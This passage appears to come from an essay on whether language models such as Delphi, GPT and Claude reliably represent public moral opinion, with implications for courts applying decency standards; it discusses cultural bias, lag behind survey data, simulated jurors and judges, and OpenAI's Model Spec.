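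Models tend to give Western answers when they are not asked to imitate a particular country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which the values of five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Researchers usually count Germany among the latter, but a model can be close to German opinion on average and still be far from it on the question before a German judge. National averages also hide differences between groups, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with individual respondents to the European Social Survey from different social backgrounds.

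A model's answer may also hide public disagreement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger and newer models, including GPT-5.1, choose one side of a moral dilemma more decisively than older ones. The study suggests that developers' training methods penalise non-committal replies. Such a model might condemn a contract just as firmly when 55 per cent of the public opposes it as when 95 per cent does.

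Yet a firm answer can change within one conversation. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) records a debate between models about a survey question on homosexuality. GPT-5.6 Terra first favoured "not a moral issue", on the grounds that sexual orientation does not need approval. It switched to "morally acceptable" after another model pointed out how people ordinarily understand the question. A thoughtful person might change her mind for the same reason, but public opinion did not change during the debate, so at least one of the two answers reported it poorly.

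### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the American researchers Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model built to answer moral questions. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, combined from existing collections and supplied by paid online workers. They called these judgements descriptive, meaning that they recorded what people think.

In its published answers, Delphi responded "It's bad" to drinking soy milk despite an allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the first answer is medical advice and the second presumably reflects a religious rule, so the label "descriptive morality" mixed several kinds of judgement. They also doubted that anyone could say what a good sample of morally relevant situations would look like, let alone show that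 Delphi's was one.

A more basic problem is that the workers' judgements are evidence of what those workers thought, but "you shouldn't" is an instruction, and the user does not learn whose opinion it was or how many people disagreed. Ramezani and Xu warn that language models should not prescribe ethics, but they admit that a different prompt could make a model do so.

A court that voids a contract because most people condemn it also goes from describing moral opinion to issuing a verdict. But on the majority reading of the decency formula, the legislature authorised that step when it enacted § 138, and the losing party can appeal. Nobody had authorised the use of Delphi to turn online workers' opinions into instructions.

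### When opinion changes

The most direct test of whether models keep up with changes in public opinion comes from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They used four rounds of the World Values Survey, from about 1999 to 2023, to place 40 countries on a map with two dimensions: traditional versus secular values, and concern with security versus concern with tolerance and self-expression. They then asked four recent models to estimate how each country's population would answer the same questions, and put the estimates on the same map.

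The models placed most countries well. Their estimates were on average between 0.15 and 0.24 from the countries' positions in the latest survey, whereas a typical country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. But when the researchers named no year, the estimates often fitted an older survey better than the latest one. The second column below shows the average lag for the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved. The third shows how much of the real movement the models reproduced in ten countries, including Germany, that had moved steadily in one direction.

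| Model | Years behind the latest survey | Share of the change reproduced (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 | 56% |

If condemnation of a practice fell by 20 percentage points over two decades, a model that reproduced 45 to 68 per cent of the change would show a fall of 9 to 14 points. The delay is a rough measure, because the surveys are several years apart. It also counts back from a country's latest survey, which may be years old. If that survey was in 2018, a model seven years behind it reflects the opinion of 2011.

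Telling the models the year of the latest survey did not bring their estimates closer to its results. Gemini was the only model whose estimates matched the periods in which countries had changed in every version of the test. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases. A model may therefore be slow to reflect a society becoming stricter after a permissive period, which the French and British figures on affairs suggest can happen.

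To judge an old will by the opinion of 1965, one could train a model only on text from that period and question it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) tried something similar with historical text and compared the model's position on eight moral questions with the oldest available polls. The model matched the polls on five, but coin tosses would match at least five about 36 per cent of the time. The polls were also more recent than the model's texts, because none from the 1930s covered these subjects, so some of the disagreement may reflect real change in opinion. Old books and newspapers also record the views of people who wrote for publication, who in 1965 seldom included housekeepers.

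### Simulated reasonable people and simulated judges

Legal scholars have begun to use models in place of the imaginary people that legal standards refer to. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like the human participants, the models judged carelessness more by what others usually do than by weighing costs and benefits, although textbooks put the weighing first. They also reproduced the puzzling finding that people think lies about important facts undermine consent less than lies about the essence of a transaction.

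The result on carelessness is more impressive, because a model that only repeated the textbooks would have put the weighing first. But the studies were already public, so the models might have learned the results from them. Arbel thinks that such simulations, within proper limits, could serve as a dictionary of what people consider reasonable. A judge could learn from it that her own reaction may be unusual, but not whether the usual reaction is fair. Tobia's experiments also suggest that people mix the normal with the ideal when they call something reasonable.

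Simulated respondents may also seem more virtuous than the public they represent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports this result for models that play survey respondents, including current ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. A court that wants the opinion of the majority would get a flattering picture of it. A court that wants the opinion of fair and just people would not necessarily get that either, because a respondent can sound virtuous without having checked the facts or treated like cases alike, which are the conditions that could make her opinion worth following.

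The same concern applies to juries. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) warns that "silicon jurors" may soon influence the law, and compares chatbots with people on questions of reasonableness. It notes that scholars have long argued that such judgements vary between social groups. If they do, a single simulated juror can reflect only one group's judgement, whereas twelve people drawn at random may disagree and debate the question.

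In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge, using a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The versions of the case varied in whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Students had behaved in much the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model decide more like the judges.

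If Haberstumpf is right that German judges choose their standard by a sense of justice, a judge like GPT-4o would apply § 138 differently. In 1970, it might well have repeated the presumption against mistresses, because the precedents supported it. But it would be less likely to follow the personal convictions of a judge like Weinkauff, at least until they had become precedent. The experiment involved only one case, and newer models may behave differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

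Other scholars are more sceptical about using models in court. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) respond to colleagues and judges who have used models to interpret the words of contracts and statutes, arguing that models are not yet ready for use in judges' chambers. Posner also doubts that models will replace human judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture he gave.

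### What OpenAI aims for

The answers people get from a model also depend on what its developer wants. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) emphasises that users should be able to adapt the models and to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, within limits that prevent real harm. Under one principle, a model should generally fulfil requests from across the spectrum of opinion. A model that follows this principle will help people with very different moral views, so its willingness to draft a contract is not evidence that most people approve of the contract.

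OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as changing with experience and public feedback. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of sensitive requests and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

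The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that the public agrees with OpenAI's principles. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They never read the document, and the model that applied it had been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI acknowledges these problems and adds that it did not show participants the changes it drew from their answers, so it may have misread those answers.

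OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It treated public opinion much as Chaskalson did in *Makwanyane*, as relevant but not decisive. But Chaskalson was interpreting a constitution that his court could not change, whereas OpenAI compared the public's views with a document that it wrote itself and can rewrite.

### Influence on the opinion they report

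If many people discuss moral questions with the same few models, the models may change the opinion that courts later try to measure. Daryani and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use language models every day. Even a small influence could matter where opinion is closely divided. If 52 per cent of the public condemns a type of contract, and one in twenty of those people changes their mind after talking to a model, the share who condemn it falls from a majority to 49.4 per cent.

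*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) provides experimental evidence for the first step. Its experiments measured participants' moral inclinations in connection with models programmed to take a moral position, and its conclusion, given in the title, is that such models change people's morality. Participants considered policies including the legalisation and regulation of prostitution. To show a change in a country's morals, rather than only in participants' views, researchers would have to follow opinion for years and separate the influence of models from that of newspapers, churches, friends and new laws.

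A model could also influence opinion without arguing for anything, because many people adjust their views to what they believe others think. If a model's information about a society is several years old, users may read in its answers that most of their neighbours still condemn something those neighbours have come to accept. Some users who have also changed their minds may then keep quiet about it, which would make the old norm last longer.

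This influence would make it harder to check a model against a survey. A judge may take agreement between the two as confirmation, although some respondents may have got their opinion from the model. Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking respondents whether they had discussed the question with an AI system and comparing those who had with those who had not. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who consult a model about morals may already have differed from the others.
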